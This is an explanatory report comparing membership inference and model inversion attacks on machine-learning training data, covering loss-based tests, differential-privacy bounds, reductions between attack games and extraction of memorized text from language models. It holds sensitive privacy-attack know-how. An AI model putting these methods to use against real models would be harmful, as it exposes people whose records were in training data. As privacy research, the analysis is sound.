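# Membership inference and model inversion: is detecting a training example the easier half of recovering it?

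## Membership inference and model inversion: what each attack asks

Membership inference and model inversion are attacks on the privacy of a machine-learning model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, a photograph or a paragraph of text, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. In model inversion, the attacker wants to use access to the model to recover training data. Both can do harm. If a model that predicts drug doses was trained only on people with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's file was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. Recovering the file would also reveal the rest of its contents.

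Researchers usually treat membership inference as the easier of the two attacks. The arguments for and against this view both start with how a model scores a record.

### How a generative model scores a record

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 90%. The whole passage then has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a user who entered the preceding text would get the passage back word for word about once in 200 attempts.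 At 50% per token, the chance falls to about one in a thousand trillion.

Numbers like these are awkward to handle, so researchers work with the loss instead. For text, the loss is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over the tokens, so a higher probability gives a lower loss. A passage whose tokens each have a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11, and one whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69.

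Some image generators work the same way, with small patches of the image in place of words. Diffusion models, another common kind, start from random noise and remove it in steps. They don't directly give a probability for a particular image, but they have a comparable loss, which is the model's error in estimating the noise that has been added to the image.

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the training records. Much of the improvement carries over to other records, since a model that fits English grammar has a lower loss on any grammatical sentence. But some improvements are specific to one record. Fitting the fact that a certain phone number follows a certain name lowers the loss on the record that contains them and on hardly any others. Records in the training set (members) therefore tend to have a lower loss than comparable records outside it (non-members).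 The average gap is the usual measure of overfitting.

### Membership inference: a yes-or-no question

Membership inference is a binary classification task that takes a model and a record and decides whether the record was in the model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the question to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained imitations of the target model on data they had chosen, so they knew which records each imitation had been trained on. They then trained a classifier to tell those records from others using the imitations' outputs. Against a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records, the attack was right more than 70% of the time. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, traces the idea to earlier work by Homer and colleagues, who studied whether published genomic statistics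 revealed that a particular person's DNA was in the pool.

The simplest test needs no trained classifier. The attacker computes a membership score, which is any number derived from the model's behaviour on the record, and answers "member" if the score passes a threshold. With loss as the score, a record counts as a member when its loss is low enough. Suppose an evaluator tries such a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with these invented results:

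| | Test answers "member" | Test answers "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 600 | 400 |
| 1,000 non-members | 300 | 700 |

The true-positive rate, the share of members that the test flags correctly, is 60%. The false-positive rate, the share of non-members that it flags wrongly, is 30%. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, call the difference between the two rates the membership advantage, here 0.30, and use a crude attack to link it directly to overfitting. If the loss can never exceed some bound B, the attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. The attacker's advantage is then exactly the average gap in loss between non-members and members, divided by B. Overfitting is thus enough to leak membership, but it is not required. Yeom and colleagues also constructed a rigged training procedure whose models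 generalize nearly as well as the originals but let anyone who holds a secret key identify members almost perfectly.

Overall accuracy, 65% in the table, can mislead. If the attacker makes the threshold so strict that the test flags only 10 of the 1,000 members and 1 of the 1,000 non-members, accuracy drops to just over 50%, about the same as random guessing. But 10 of the 11 flagged records are members. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard.

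False positives matter even more to an attacker who has no particular record in mind and tests a long list of candidate records. If the list holds a million candidates and 1,000 of them are members, the test from the table flags 600 members along with roughly 300,000 non-members. Although the test clearly beats chance on a balanced sample, it is close to useless for finding members in such a list.

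Researchers summarize a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve). If higher scores mean an example is more likely to be a member, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Raw loss is a weak membership score because some records are easier to predict than others. A proverb has a low loss even if it was not in the training set, and a string of random characters can have a high loss even if it was. Stronger tests correct for this with reference models, which the attacker trains on known data, some with the record and some without, to estimate the loss to expect in each case. Training these models takes a lot of computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov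 and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them to run one of the strongest known tests on language models of up to a billion parameters. When the target model had trained for only one pass over its data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7.

### Model inversion: a term with two uses

The term "model inversion" comes from a study by Fredrikson and colleagues of a model that recommends a starting dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. An attacker who knows everything about a patient except one genetic marker can try each possible value and keep the one that best fits the known dose, allowing for how common each value is. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the attack to images of faces. Given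 only a person's name and access to a facial-recognition model, the attacker searches for the image that the model assigns to that name with the highest confidence. For the most vulnerable of three models, the more skilled human judges used the resulting image to pick the right person out of a line-up close to 95% of the time.

These two attacks established the narrow sense of "model inversion", which means recovering either a missing attribute or a typical input for a class. Neither result has to be a training record. Shokri and colleagues objected that the recovered face characterizes a class and need not match any photograph in the training set, and NIST's taxonomy makes the same distinction. Inferring a missing attribute raises a different problem, because if a genetic marker is associated with a certain dose in the general population, the attack works equally well on people whose data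 the developer never had. Yeom and colleagues therefore count only how much better the attacker does on members than on everyone else.

Other researchers use "model inversion" broadly, for any attack that recovers training data or their features from a model. This report uses the broad sense from here on. Reconstruction is the demanding form of inversion, because the attacker must output an actual training record without being given it. In extraction, the attacker does this by getting a generative model to output the record. Extraction is targeted when the attacker supplies the text that comes before the record. Generative models are especially vulnerable to extraction because they are built to produce outputs that resemble their training data.

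*ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for testing models against several attacks, defines both tasks as functions. Apart from any extra data the attacker may hold, membership inference takes a record and a model and returns "member" or "non-member", while inversion takes only a model and returns training samples. Because inversion does not start with a record, reconstructing one requires a search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^235 possible passages of 50 tokens, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels can take more than 10^7,000 forms. No attacker can run a membership test on all of them, so a workable reconstruction attack must use prior knowledge or the model itself to narrow the candidates.

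Prior knowledge also complicates what counts as success. Some records are easy to guess without any access to the model, and the chance of guessing a record this way is its prior probability. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) therefore distinguishes extraction, which depends on the absolute probability that the model outputs a protected text, from reconstruction, which depends on how far access to the model raises the attacker's chances above the prior. A famous passage from a copyrighted book could score high on extraction and low on reconstruction. The publisher would still have a grievance, but only the gain over the prior shows how much the attacker learned from the model.

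### Access to the model

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. With white-box access, they have the model's parameters and can compute whatever they like from them. Everyone has white-box access to openly released models.

Commercial services differ in how many token probabilities they return. Liu, Evans and Xiong report that, as of April 2026, Google's Gemini gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for the top five, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude gave none. The ordinary loss test for membership needs the probabilities of the tokens in the record, so it can't be run on a service that returns only text. Because extraction needs only text, an attacker who can't compute a single membership score may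 still be able to prompt the model to output a training passage, although confirming that the passage was in the training data would take other evidence.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers the extreme case of an attacker who has the model's parameters, the training algorithm and every training record except one. Nobody expects to meet such an attacker in practice, but the assumption is useful because a defence that works against this attacker also works against anyone who knows less. The field's main formal definition of privacy implicitly relies on the same assumption.

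### Differential privacy

That definition is differential privacy. It guarantees that changing one record in the training data changes the distribution of trained models only slightly. The guarantee concerns a distribution because training is random, and developers usually obtain it by adding noise during training. In the form that Yeom and colleagues use, a training algorithm A is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single record, and for every possible model m,

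Pr[A(S) = m] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) = m].

At ε = 0 the record has no influence, and larger values allow more. Under the formula, any membership test's true-positive rate on a given record is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags a non-member 1% of the time can correctly flag a member at most 2.7% of the time. With ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so at the same false-positive rate the formula places no limit on the true-positive rate. Smaller values of ε require more noise, which typically makes the model less accurate.

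### The claim that membership inference is easier

Membership inference is commonly considered easier than reconstruction. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, a survey of attacks on image models, argue that reconstruction is more challenging because it is "a search problem", while membership inference is "a decision problem". Perfect reconstruction would reveal whether any given record was in the training set. To reconstruct the training set from membership inference, an attacker would need a list that contains all the training records and a test that makes no mistakes, and Wen and colleagues consider both unrealistic. More recent papers rank the attacks the same way. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) calls membership inference "a strictly easier question", and Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical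 Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, observe that a reconstruction algorithm implicitly solves membership inference for every record it outputs.

However, an attack that recovers five training passages establishes membership only for those five, so it can't replace a test that works on any record the attacker chooses. The survey's argument also has a gap. Wen and colleagues knew of no attempt to use membership inference for reconstruction, but NIST describes one against the language model GPT-2. Researchers generated text from the model and then used a membership test to pick out the memorized parts. They didn't need a complete list of possible texts because the model supplied the candidates.

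Much of the disagreement comes from the word "easier", which can mean at least three things. First, membership inference may need less information from the model. Balle and colleagues describe membership as a single bit, the minimal level of leakage, and place reconstruction at the other extreme. But membership inference also needs more information in one respect, because the attacker must already have the record. Second, it may need less computation, because scoring one record can take a single query, while a blind search through all possible records would never finish. With a generative model, however, the search may only require typing in the opening words and reading what follows. Third, membership inference may succeed more often in practice. That depends on the particular model and records, and can't be determined from the size of the search space or the number of bits.

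## Theory: what recovering a record requires beyond detecting it

### A reconstruction attack is also a membership test

An attacker who can reconstruct a training record can also detect it. Balle and colleagues prove this for the informed attacker described above, who knows every training record but one. In their membership game, this attacker also receives two candidates for the missing record, z₀ and z₁. The developer picks one with a fair coin flip, trains the model on it and the known records, and releases the model. The attacker must then identify which candidate the developer used.

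Suppose the attacker has a reconstruction attack that outputs an approximate record ẑ. Write ℓ(a, b) for the distance between two records, such as the difference between two images' pixels, and suppose that the error of the reconstruction is less than half the distance between the candidates. If the developer used z₀, then

ℓ(ẑ, z₀) < ½ ℓ(z₀, z₁) ≤ ½ [ℓ(ẑ, z₀) + ℓ(ẑ, z₁)].

The second step follows from the triangle inequality, because going from z₀ to z₁ through ẑ can't be shorter than going directly. Subtracting ½ ℓ(ẑ, z₀) from both ends leaves ℓ(ẑ, z₀) < ℓ(ẑ, z₁). The reconstruction is therefore closer to the candidate that the developer used, so the attacker guesses correctly by naming the closer candidate.

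*SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) states the result for reconstruction attacks that sometimes fail. If the reconstruction is accurate enough with probability γ, the membership advantage is at least 2γ − 1. An attack that works 90% of the time therefore gives an advantage of at least 0.8.

For attacks that work less than half the time, 2γ − 1 is negative and the formula gives no information. Such an attack can still make an excellent membership test if the records are hard to guess. Suppose an attack recovers a random nine-digit number 10% of the time, and the attacker flags a candidate number as a member only when it exactly matches the attack's output. The test's true-positive rate is 10%, and its false-positive rate is one in a billion because a random number not used in training matches the output only by chance.

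The proof also implies that if no attacker with this much knowledge can tell which candidate the developer used, then no such attacker can accurately reconstruct the record.

### Conditions on the proof

The reverse argument requires both attackers to know the same things, and the membership game is very easy to win for someone who knows every other record. If the training algorithm involves no randomness, that attacker can train a model on the known records plus each candidate and check which model matches the released one. Ordinary membership attackers can't do this because they don't know the other records. An ordinary attack with an AUC of 0.51 is therefore no evidence that the better-informed attacker would fail, and it doesn't rule out a better ordinary attack either. The reverse argument needs a guarantee that covers every possible attacker, which differential privacy provides.

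The attack's output must also depend on which record the developer used. In the two-candidate game, guessing from general knowledge gives no advantage. An attacker who always answers z₀ is right half the time, so 2γ − 1 is zero. But text that is easy to guess still counts as extracted, and Liu, Evans and Xiong show that a bound on membership inference therefore does not by itself bound extraction.

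The condition on distance also excludes some harmful attacks. If two photographs of the same person were taken a second apart, a reconstruction could show the face clearly and still be too rough to reveal which photograph was in the training set. Balle and colleagues make a related point about a photograph of a car, where recovering the licence plate may breach the owner's privacy even if the background is wrong. An evaluator can choose a distance that measures only the plate, but two photographs of the same car are then at distance zero, so no reconstruction can meet the requirement of coming within half that distance.

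### Counting the information

The proof shows that an accurate reconstruction is enough to tell whether a record was in the training data. That answer takes one bit, but specifying a whole record takes many more. A random nine-digit number takes about 30 bits, a 50-token passage of the kind counted earlier takes up to 780, and a small colour image takes up to 24,576.

These figures are maximums, because the attacker needs from the target model only the information that general knowledge doesn't supply. For a record with prior probability p, that is log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a language model that never saw a 50-token passage gives each token a probability of 10%. An attacker who guesses with that model still needs about 166 bits from the target model. For a stock phrase, the attacker may need almost none.

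A yes-or-no answer about a record gives an attacker one bit, which can at most double the chance of reconstructing the record, because the attacker can make at most two different guesses, one for each answer. Similarly, k bits can multiply the chance by at most 2^k. The attacker therefore needs at least 29 bits about the nine-digit number to have an even chance of recovering it.

Large models have room for far more than that. A model with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each occupies 16 billion bits. The count gives the minimum that a model must retain from training for reconstruction to work. Whether a particular model retains that much has to be measured.

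An attacker can also run many membership tests to recover a nine-digit number. Thirty yes-or-no questions would identify it if each one halved the remaining possibilities, as "is the first digit below five?" roughly does. But a test that accepts only complete records eliminates one wrong number at a time, so the attacker would need about half a billion tests on average. Whether an attacker can reconstruct a record from membership tests therefore depends heavily on being able to score partial records or having a short list of candidates.

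### What differential privacy allows

Differential privacy turns this comparison into numbers. Liu, Evans and Xiong use a bound from Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*. If the training algorithm is differentially private with parameter ε, an attacker whose prior probability of guessing the record is p succeeds after seeing the model with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

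The proof is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Before the attacker sees the model, the odds that a guess is correct are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies these odds by the probability of training this model if the guess is correct, divided by the probability of training it if the guess is wrong. The two cases differ in only one training record, so differential privacy keeps this ratio at or below e^ε. The new odds are therefore at most e^ε × p/(1 − p), and converting them back to a probability gives the formula.

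The formula gives these upper limits on the attacker's chance of success:

| What the attacker has to guess | Without the model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally likely records | 50% | 73% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| A random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.027% | 23% | over 99.99% |
| A random nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion | 3 in a million | 33% |

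The top row is the informed membership game. At ε = 8, the guarantee permits near-certain detection but limits the chance of recovering a random nine-digit number to about 3 in a million. This is because the factor of nearly 3,000 that ε = 8 allows is equivalent to 11.5 bits, which is more than enough to answer a one-bit question but far too little to recover a 30-bit number. The limit for the nine-digit number doesn't reach 50% until ε is about 20.7.

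Practical training methods usually provide a slightly weaker guarantee, with a second parameter, δ (delta), that allows for rare failures and is added to the bound. Swanberg and colleagues use δ = 0.00001 in their experiments. This raises the limit for the nine-digit number at ε = 8 from 3 to 13 in a million, so δ accounts for most of the risk the guarantee allows.

Balle and colleagues had earlier derived a simpler limit, p × e^ε, from the matching test described above, in which the attacker flags a candidate only if the reconstruction matches it. The test's true-positive rate equals the reconstruction attack's success rate, and its false-positive rate on random candidates is at most p. Differential privacy keeps the true-positive rate within e^ε times the false-positive rate. For the nine-digit number at ε = 8, the two limits are practically the same. For two candidates at ε = 1, the simpler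 limit is 136%, which rules out nothing, while the newer one is 73%.

Researchers studying information leakage already knew the tighter formula for equally likely records. Swanberg and colleagues extend it to records that differ in how easy they are to guess, to approximate reconstructions, and to attacks on many records at once. They also show that no formula based only on ε and p can be tighter in general. Their example is randomized response, which reports a person's true value with a set probability and otherwise reports another value at random. If the possible values are about equally likely, the best attacker reaches the formula's limit exactly.

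#### High-dimensional records

For images and other records made of many numbers, Balle and colleagues count a reconstruction as successful if it falls within some fixed distance η (eta) of the record. Suppose the attacker knows only that the record lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, with every point equally likely. The volume of a ball shrinks with the d-th power of its radius, so a blind guess succeeds with probability at most η^d. After seeing the model, the attacker succeeds with probability at most

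η^d × e^ε = e^(ε − d × ln(1/η)).

If ε grows more slowly than d, this probability falls exponentially as records get larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so with η = 0.9 the attacker's chance is only about 10^−97, even at ε = 100. Balle and colleagues prove a similar result for an attacker whose uncertainty follows a bell curve around a best guess.

This result helps explain why large values of ε stopped Balle and colleagues' reconstruction attacks on image classifiers, but it depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the ball. An attacker who has narrowed the record down to ten photographs has a prior chance of about 10% of guessing it, no matter how many pixels each one has. With two candidates, reconstruction and membership inference are the same attack, and Balle and colleagues prove that a training method that prevents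 exact reconstruction for every possible pair of candidates must be differentially private.

#### Secrets that people choose

Random numbers are also the easiest secrets to protect. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the largest ε that would limit an attacker's advantage to 0.05 for three kinds of secret, where advantage is the gain over the prior divided by the largest possible gain. ε can be as high as 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, but only 2.37 for names in the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from an American energy company, and 0.25 for nine-digit passwords that people choose themselves. The passwords are as long as the random numbers, but some, such as 123456789, are very common. An audit that plants only random secrets in the training data would greatly underestimate the risk to people with common ones.

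The theoretical bounds can also be well above what real attacks achieve. The same researchers trained GPT-2 with differential privacy on 100 planted secrets, each drawn from ten possible tokens. When the ten tokens were equally likely, the bound almost exactly matched the best possible attack on an idealized version of the noise. It was looser when some tokens were more likely than others. At ε = 10, the attack on the actual model did much worse than the idealized attack, probably in part because the attacker saw only the final parameters, while the privacy guarantee covers an attacker who sees every step of training.

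### The same contrast in published statistics

Researchers found a similar contrast in attacks on tables of statistics before they studied machine-learning models. Dinur and Nissim (2003) considered a database with one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether the person has a certain disease. The attacker can ask how many people in any subset have the disease, and every answer is within E of the true count.

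Suppose first that the attacker gets an answer for every possible subset and then picks any database consistent with all the answers. Some people who have the disease may appear healthy in the attacker's version. The true count of disease cases in this group and the attacker's count are both within E of the published answer, so they differ by at most 2E. Since the attacker's count is zero, the group has at most 2E people. The same argument covers healthy people whom the attacker marks as ill, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people in total. If every answer is accurate to within n/400, the attacker recovers at least 99% of the database.

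No one could publish an answer for every subset of a large group. With a realistic number of questions, Dinur and Nissim's attack needs errors smaller than about √n, where n is the number of people in the database. For 10,000 people, the counts must be accurate to well within 100.

Membership tests can work with much noisier statistics. Homer and colleagues (2008) compared a person's genetic markers with the marker frequencies in a DNA pool and in the general population. If the person contributed to the pool, its frequencies shift slightly towards that person's values at each marker, and these shifts add up over many markers.

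A simplified calculation shows how much noise such a test can tolerate. Suppose there are d independent yes-or-no markers, each present in half the population, and n people in the pool. For each marker, the attacker multiplies the person's deviation from the population average by the pool's deviation, and adds up the products. The total averages d/(4n) for a member and zero for a non-member. If the published frequencies are exact, the total's standard deviation is about √(d/n)/4, so the test works once there are several times as many markers as people in the pool.

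Random errors in the published frequencies widen the spread of the totals, but the attacker can compensate by using more markers. Suppose the pool has 1,000 people and the publisher adds independent errors of about ten percentage points to each frequency. With 400,000 markers, the average totals for members and non-members are still about three standard deviations apart. These errors amount to about 100 people per count, or roughly three times √n, and √n is the scale of error at which Dinur and Nissim's attack stops working.

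Dwork, Smith, Steinke and Ullman (2017) make the same general comparison in their survey *Exposed!*, which calls membership inference "tracing". Tracing tolerates more error than reconstruction if the publisher releases enough statistics, but it requires much more prior knowledge of the target. In the example, the attacker must already have the person's values for all 400,000 markers, while Dinur and Nissim's attacker starts with none of the secret bits.

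### A ranking in the opposite order

One theoretical ranking seems to contradict all of this. Researchers often describe privacy attacks as games between an attacker and a developer, and Salem and colleagues worked out which games are reducible to which. Liu, Evans and Xiong summarize part of the result as a chain:

differential-privacy game ⪯ reconstruction ⪯ membership inference ≈ attribute inference.

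In the differential-privacy game, the attacker chooses the two datasets and must identify which one the developer used. In attribute inference, the attacker fills in a missing part of a record. The symbol ⪯ means that the game on the left is no harder to win than the one on the right, in the sense that any attack on the right-hand game yields an attack on the left-hand one with at least c times the advantage. Liu, Evans and Xiong describe c as a constant around 1 or more. On that reading, a good membership test would give an equally good reconstruction attack.

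The original theorem is much weaker. Salem and colleagues build the reconstruction attack by choosing one possible record at random, running the membership test on it, and outputting it if the test classifies it as a member. The constant c is therefore 1 divided by the number of possible records. If the record is a nine-digit number, a perfect membership test guarantees a reconstruction advantage of only one in a billion. Salem and colleagues warn that the "at most as hard" reading can mislead when the constant is very small.

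How much detecting a record helps an attacker infer a missing attribute depends on how many values that attribute can take. Yeom and colleagues proved that with m possible values, the attacker keeps 1/m of the advantage from membership inference. That is half for a yes-or-no attribute and a millionth for an address with a million possibilities.

Salem and colleagues also prove that preventing membership inference doesn't always prevent reconstruction, which at first seems to contradict the proof by Balle and colleagues. Their example "model" is just the sum of n random bits, one from each person. An ordinary membership attacker knows one person's bit but not the others. With 10,000 people, the sum typically varies by about 50 from one random dataset to another, while any one person's bit changes it by at most 1. The attacker's advantage is therefore at most 1/√n, or 0.01. A reconstruction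 attacker who knows the other 9,999 bits can subtract them from the sum and recover the last one every time.

The difference comes entirely from what each attacker knows. If the membership attacker also knows the other 9,999 bits, the same subtraction shows at once which of two candidate bits the developer used. The proof by Balle and colleagues holds because it gives both attackers this knowledge. The original results therefore support different orders under different assumptions:

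| Membership attacker knows | Reconstruction attacker knows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| All other records and two candidates | All other records and the same two candidates | Accurate reconstruction gives a membership test |
| One candidate and the general distribution of records | All other records | Membership inference can fail while reconstruction succeeds |
| One candidate and the general distribution of records | All other records and the general distribution | A membership test gives a reconstruction attack, but its advantage is divided by the number of possible records |

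Attacks on deployed language models fit none of these rows well, because someone attempting extraction usually doesn't know the rest of the training data either.

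## Theory: when a membership test can be turned into a reconstruction attack

An attacker who doesn't know the rest of the training data may still have a membership test that works fairly well. The simplest way to recover data with it is to list possible records, test each one and keep those that the test flags. Success depends on how many possible records there are and how often the test flags one that wasn't in the training data.

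### Filling in one missing attribute

Yeom and colleagues studied the easiest case, in which the attacker knows everything about a person except one attribute with m possible values. In the basic attack, the attacker completes the record with a random value and outputs that value only if the membership test classifies the record as a member. The random value is correct with probability 1/m, which explains the factor described above. In a better version, the attacker tries all m values and, if the test flags several, outputs the one most common in the population.

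Yeom and colleagues tried both versions on models that predict warfarin doses, using records from 4,819 patients and treating one genetic marker at a time as missing. Trying every value worked much better than trying one at random. It also beat the original warfarin attack by Fredrikson and colleagues, especially when the model was badly overfitted. But on a set of Netflix ratings, no attack could effectively infer whether a user had rated a particular film.

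Part of the explanation is how strongly the missing attribute affects the prediction. Suppose the marker has two equally likely values and changes the predicted dose by τ. The attacker picks the value that gives the smaller error, which is the same as picking the record with the lower loss. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ₁ on members and σ₂ on non-members, the attacker's advantage is

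Φ(τ / 2σ₁) − Φ(τ / 2σ₂),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ₁ = 1 mg and σ₂ = 2 mg, the formula gives:

| Marker's effect on the predicted dose | Correct on members | Correct on non-members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mg | 54% | 52% | 0.02 |
| 3 mg | 93% | 77% | 0.16 |
| 12 mg | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The attacker learns much more about members than about other people only when a marker has a moderate effect. If the effect is almost zero, the attacker has to guess the marker, and if it is very large, the attacker can infer the marker for everybody, whether or not the developer used their records.

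Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, tried to repeat these results on classifiers, which predict a category instead of a number, but got a different result. They ran five membership attacks on neural networks and three other kinds of model. The attacks could tell members from ordinary non-members, but the attribute attacks built on them had a negligible advantage, even on highly overfitted models.

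The membership tests failed because the wrong candidates were too similar to the right one. In a shopping dataset, for example, each record lists which products a customer bought. Changing one product gives a record that is just as plausible and almost identical to the original. If the test flags both versions as members, the attacker still doesn't know whether the customer bought the product. Zhao and colleagues call the ability to tell a member from a close neighbour "strong membership inference". They prove that ordinary membership inference doesn't guarantee this ability, and that no attribute attack can succeed without it, even one that doesn't use a membership test. Attackers did better when a value close to the true one counted as a success.

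This result is consistent with the 1/m theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the attacker beats random guessing on members. Take a yes-or-no attribute and a test that rejects all ordinary non-members but flags every member's record whichever value the attribute has. The attacker guesses at random, is right half the time on members, and gives no answer for non-members. Yeom and colleagues define advantage as success on members minus success on non-members, so this attacker has an advantage of 0.5 despite doing no better than chance on members. They acknowledge that, under their definition, an attacker can gain advantage by doing badly on non-members.

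### From one attribute to a whole record

The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of missing attributes. Suppose the attacker's test has a false-positive rate of 1%, even for close neighbours of a member, which is a generous assumption. If one yes-or-no attribute is missing, there is one wrong candidate, and the test has a 1% chance of flagging it. If ten are missing, there are 1,023 wrong candidates, and the test flags about ten of them along with the true record. If 30 are missing, it flags about 11 million wrong candidates.

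The same arithmetic applies to any list. If the list has N candidates, n of which are members, a test with true-positive rate q and false-positive rate β flags on average

q × n members and β × (N − n) non-members.

An attacker who tests N candidates needs a false-positive rate of about δ/N or less to keep the expected number of false records below a small number δ. No test comes anywhere near that rate when the candidates are all 10^235 possible passages of 50 tokens, so the attacker needs a much shorter list that still contains the training records.

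### Levi and Dagan's reduction

Levi and Dagan prove that such a search succeeds if the attacker can design the data distribution. They describe the attack as a game:

1. The attacker designs a family of data distributions, each labelled by a parameter θ, and a rule for drawing θ at random.
2. A random draw fixes θ, and the attacker learns its value.
3. The attacker samples N candidate records from the distribution labelled θ. From then on, these candidates are the only possible records, and all are equally likely.
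4. The developer trains a model on n records sampled at random from the candidates, without seeing the full list or θ.
5. The attacker receives the model and runs a membership test on every candidate.

The list has N = n²/δ candidates, where δ is now also the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. The membership test must have a true-positive rate, which Levi and Dagan call recall, of at least q, and a false-positive rate of no more than about δ²/n². Both conditions must hold for the distribution in step 3, because the developer's data come from it. A test that works on some other dataset may not meet them.

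The theorem gives these quantities only up to constant factors, so this example sets every constant to 1. Suppose the developer trains on n = 1,000 records, the attacker accepts a failure chance of δ = 0.01, and the test finds 20% of members. The list then has 1,000²/0.01 = 100 million candidates. Only one in 100,000 is a training record, so picking candidates at random would almost never find one. The test's false-positive rate must be at most 0.01²/1,000², or one in 10 billion.

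The proof first deals with repeated records. The developer might sample the same candidate twice, in which case the attacker would recover one record where the training set has two. The chance that all n draws are different is at least

(1 − n/N)^n ≥ 1 − n²/N = 1 − δ.

This is why the list needs n²/δ candidates. In the example, the chance of a repeat is about 0.5%, below the bound of 1%.

The next step bounds the chance of any false positive. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. With N candidates, the chance that the test wrongly flags even one is therefore at most

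N × δ²/n² = (n²/δ) × (δ²/n²) = δ.

So with 99% probability, every record that the attacker outputs is a real training record.

The test flags q × n = 200 training records on average. A repeat or a false positive makes the attack fail at most 2% of the time, and even if the attacker lost all 1,000 records in those cases, the average would fall by only 20. The attacker therefore recovers about 200 records on average, and that average is at least 180. This bound is useful only if δ is small compared with q. If the test found only 1% of members, it would flag ten records on average, and subtracting 20 would make the lower bound negative.

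The argument works for any training method and any test that meets the conditions. Most of the difficulty is in the false-positive rate, as the same example shows for weaker tests:

| False-positive rate | True records flagged | False records flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 200 | 0.01 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

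Carlini and colleagues recommend judging membership tests at a strict false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the test here would accept 100,000 false records along with the 200 real ones. But the theorem's requirement is stricter than many attackers need, because it doesn't allow any mistakes. A false-positive rate of one in a million would be enough for an attacker who needs only two-thirds of the output to be real.

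The search can also use a test that misses four members out of five, as long as it almost never flags a non-member. Wen and colleagues assumed a perfect test in *SoK*.

Checking that a real test is this reliable would be very hard. An evaluator who sees no false positives among 10,000 non-members can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.03%. Confirming a rate of one in 10 billion the same way would take about 30 billion non-members. Levi and Dagan avoid this problem because the attacker designed the distribution and can calculate the rate.

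A shorter list makes the task much easier. If the same 1,000 training records were on a list of 10,000 candidates, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag nine records alongside the 200 it correctly flags. The game allows the attacker to fix the list in advance. Real attackers can't do this, but they may get likely candidates from a generative model, and those who can score text token by token can discard most wrong continuations early.

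### Searching a domain too large to list

The reduction handles 100 million possible records, but natural data have far more. Levi and Dagan's second theorem concerns exponentially many possible records in a setting called stochastic convex optimization. The training algorithm, or learner, receives n random records from an unknown distribution and chooses a vector of parameters, aiming to minimize the average loss on new records. "Convex" means that the loss, as a function of the parameters, has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Linear regression has this property, but deep neural networks generally don't. For any distribution, an ε-learner comes within ε of the lowest possible average loss with high probability.

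Levi and Dagan work with a simple problem of this kind. Each record is a unit vector with d entries, each either +1/√d or −1/√d. The model is a vector of length at most 1, and its loss on a record is low when the two point in the same direction. The best model therefore points in the direction of the average record. A good learner needs on the order of 1/ε² records to find that direction, however large d is.

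#### Why accurate learners leak membership

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that membership inference is unavoidable here. For every ε-learner that uses about as few records as possible, there is a distribution on which an attacker can identify a constant fraction of the training set. If d is large enough, the chance that the attacker wrongly flags even one of n fresh records stays below any limit set in advance.

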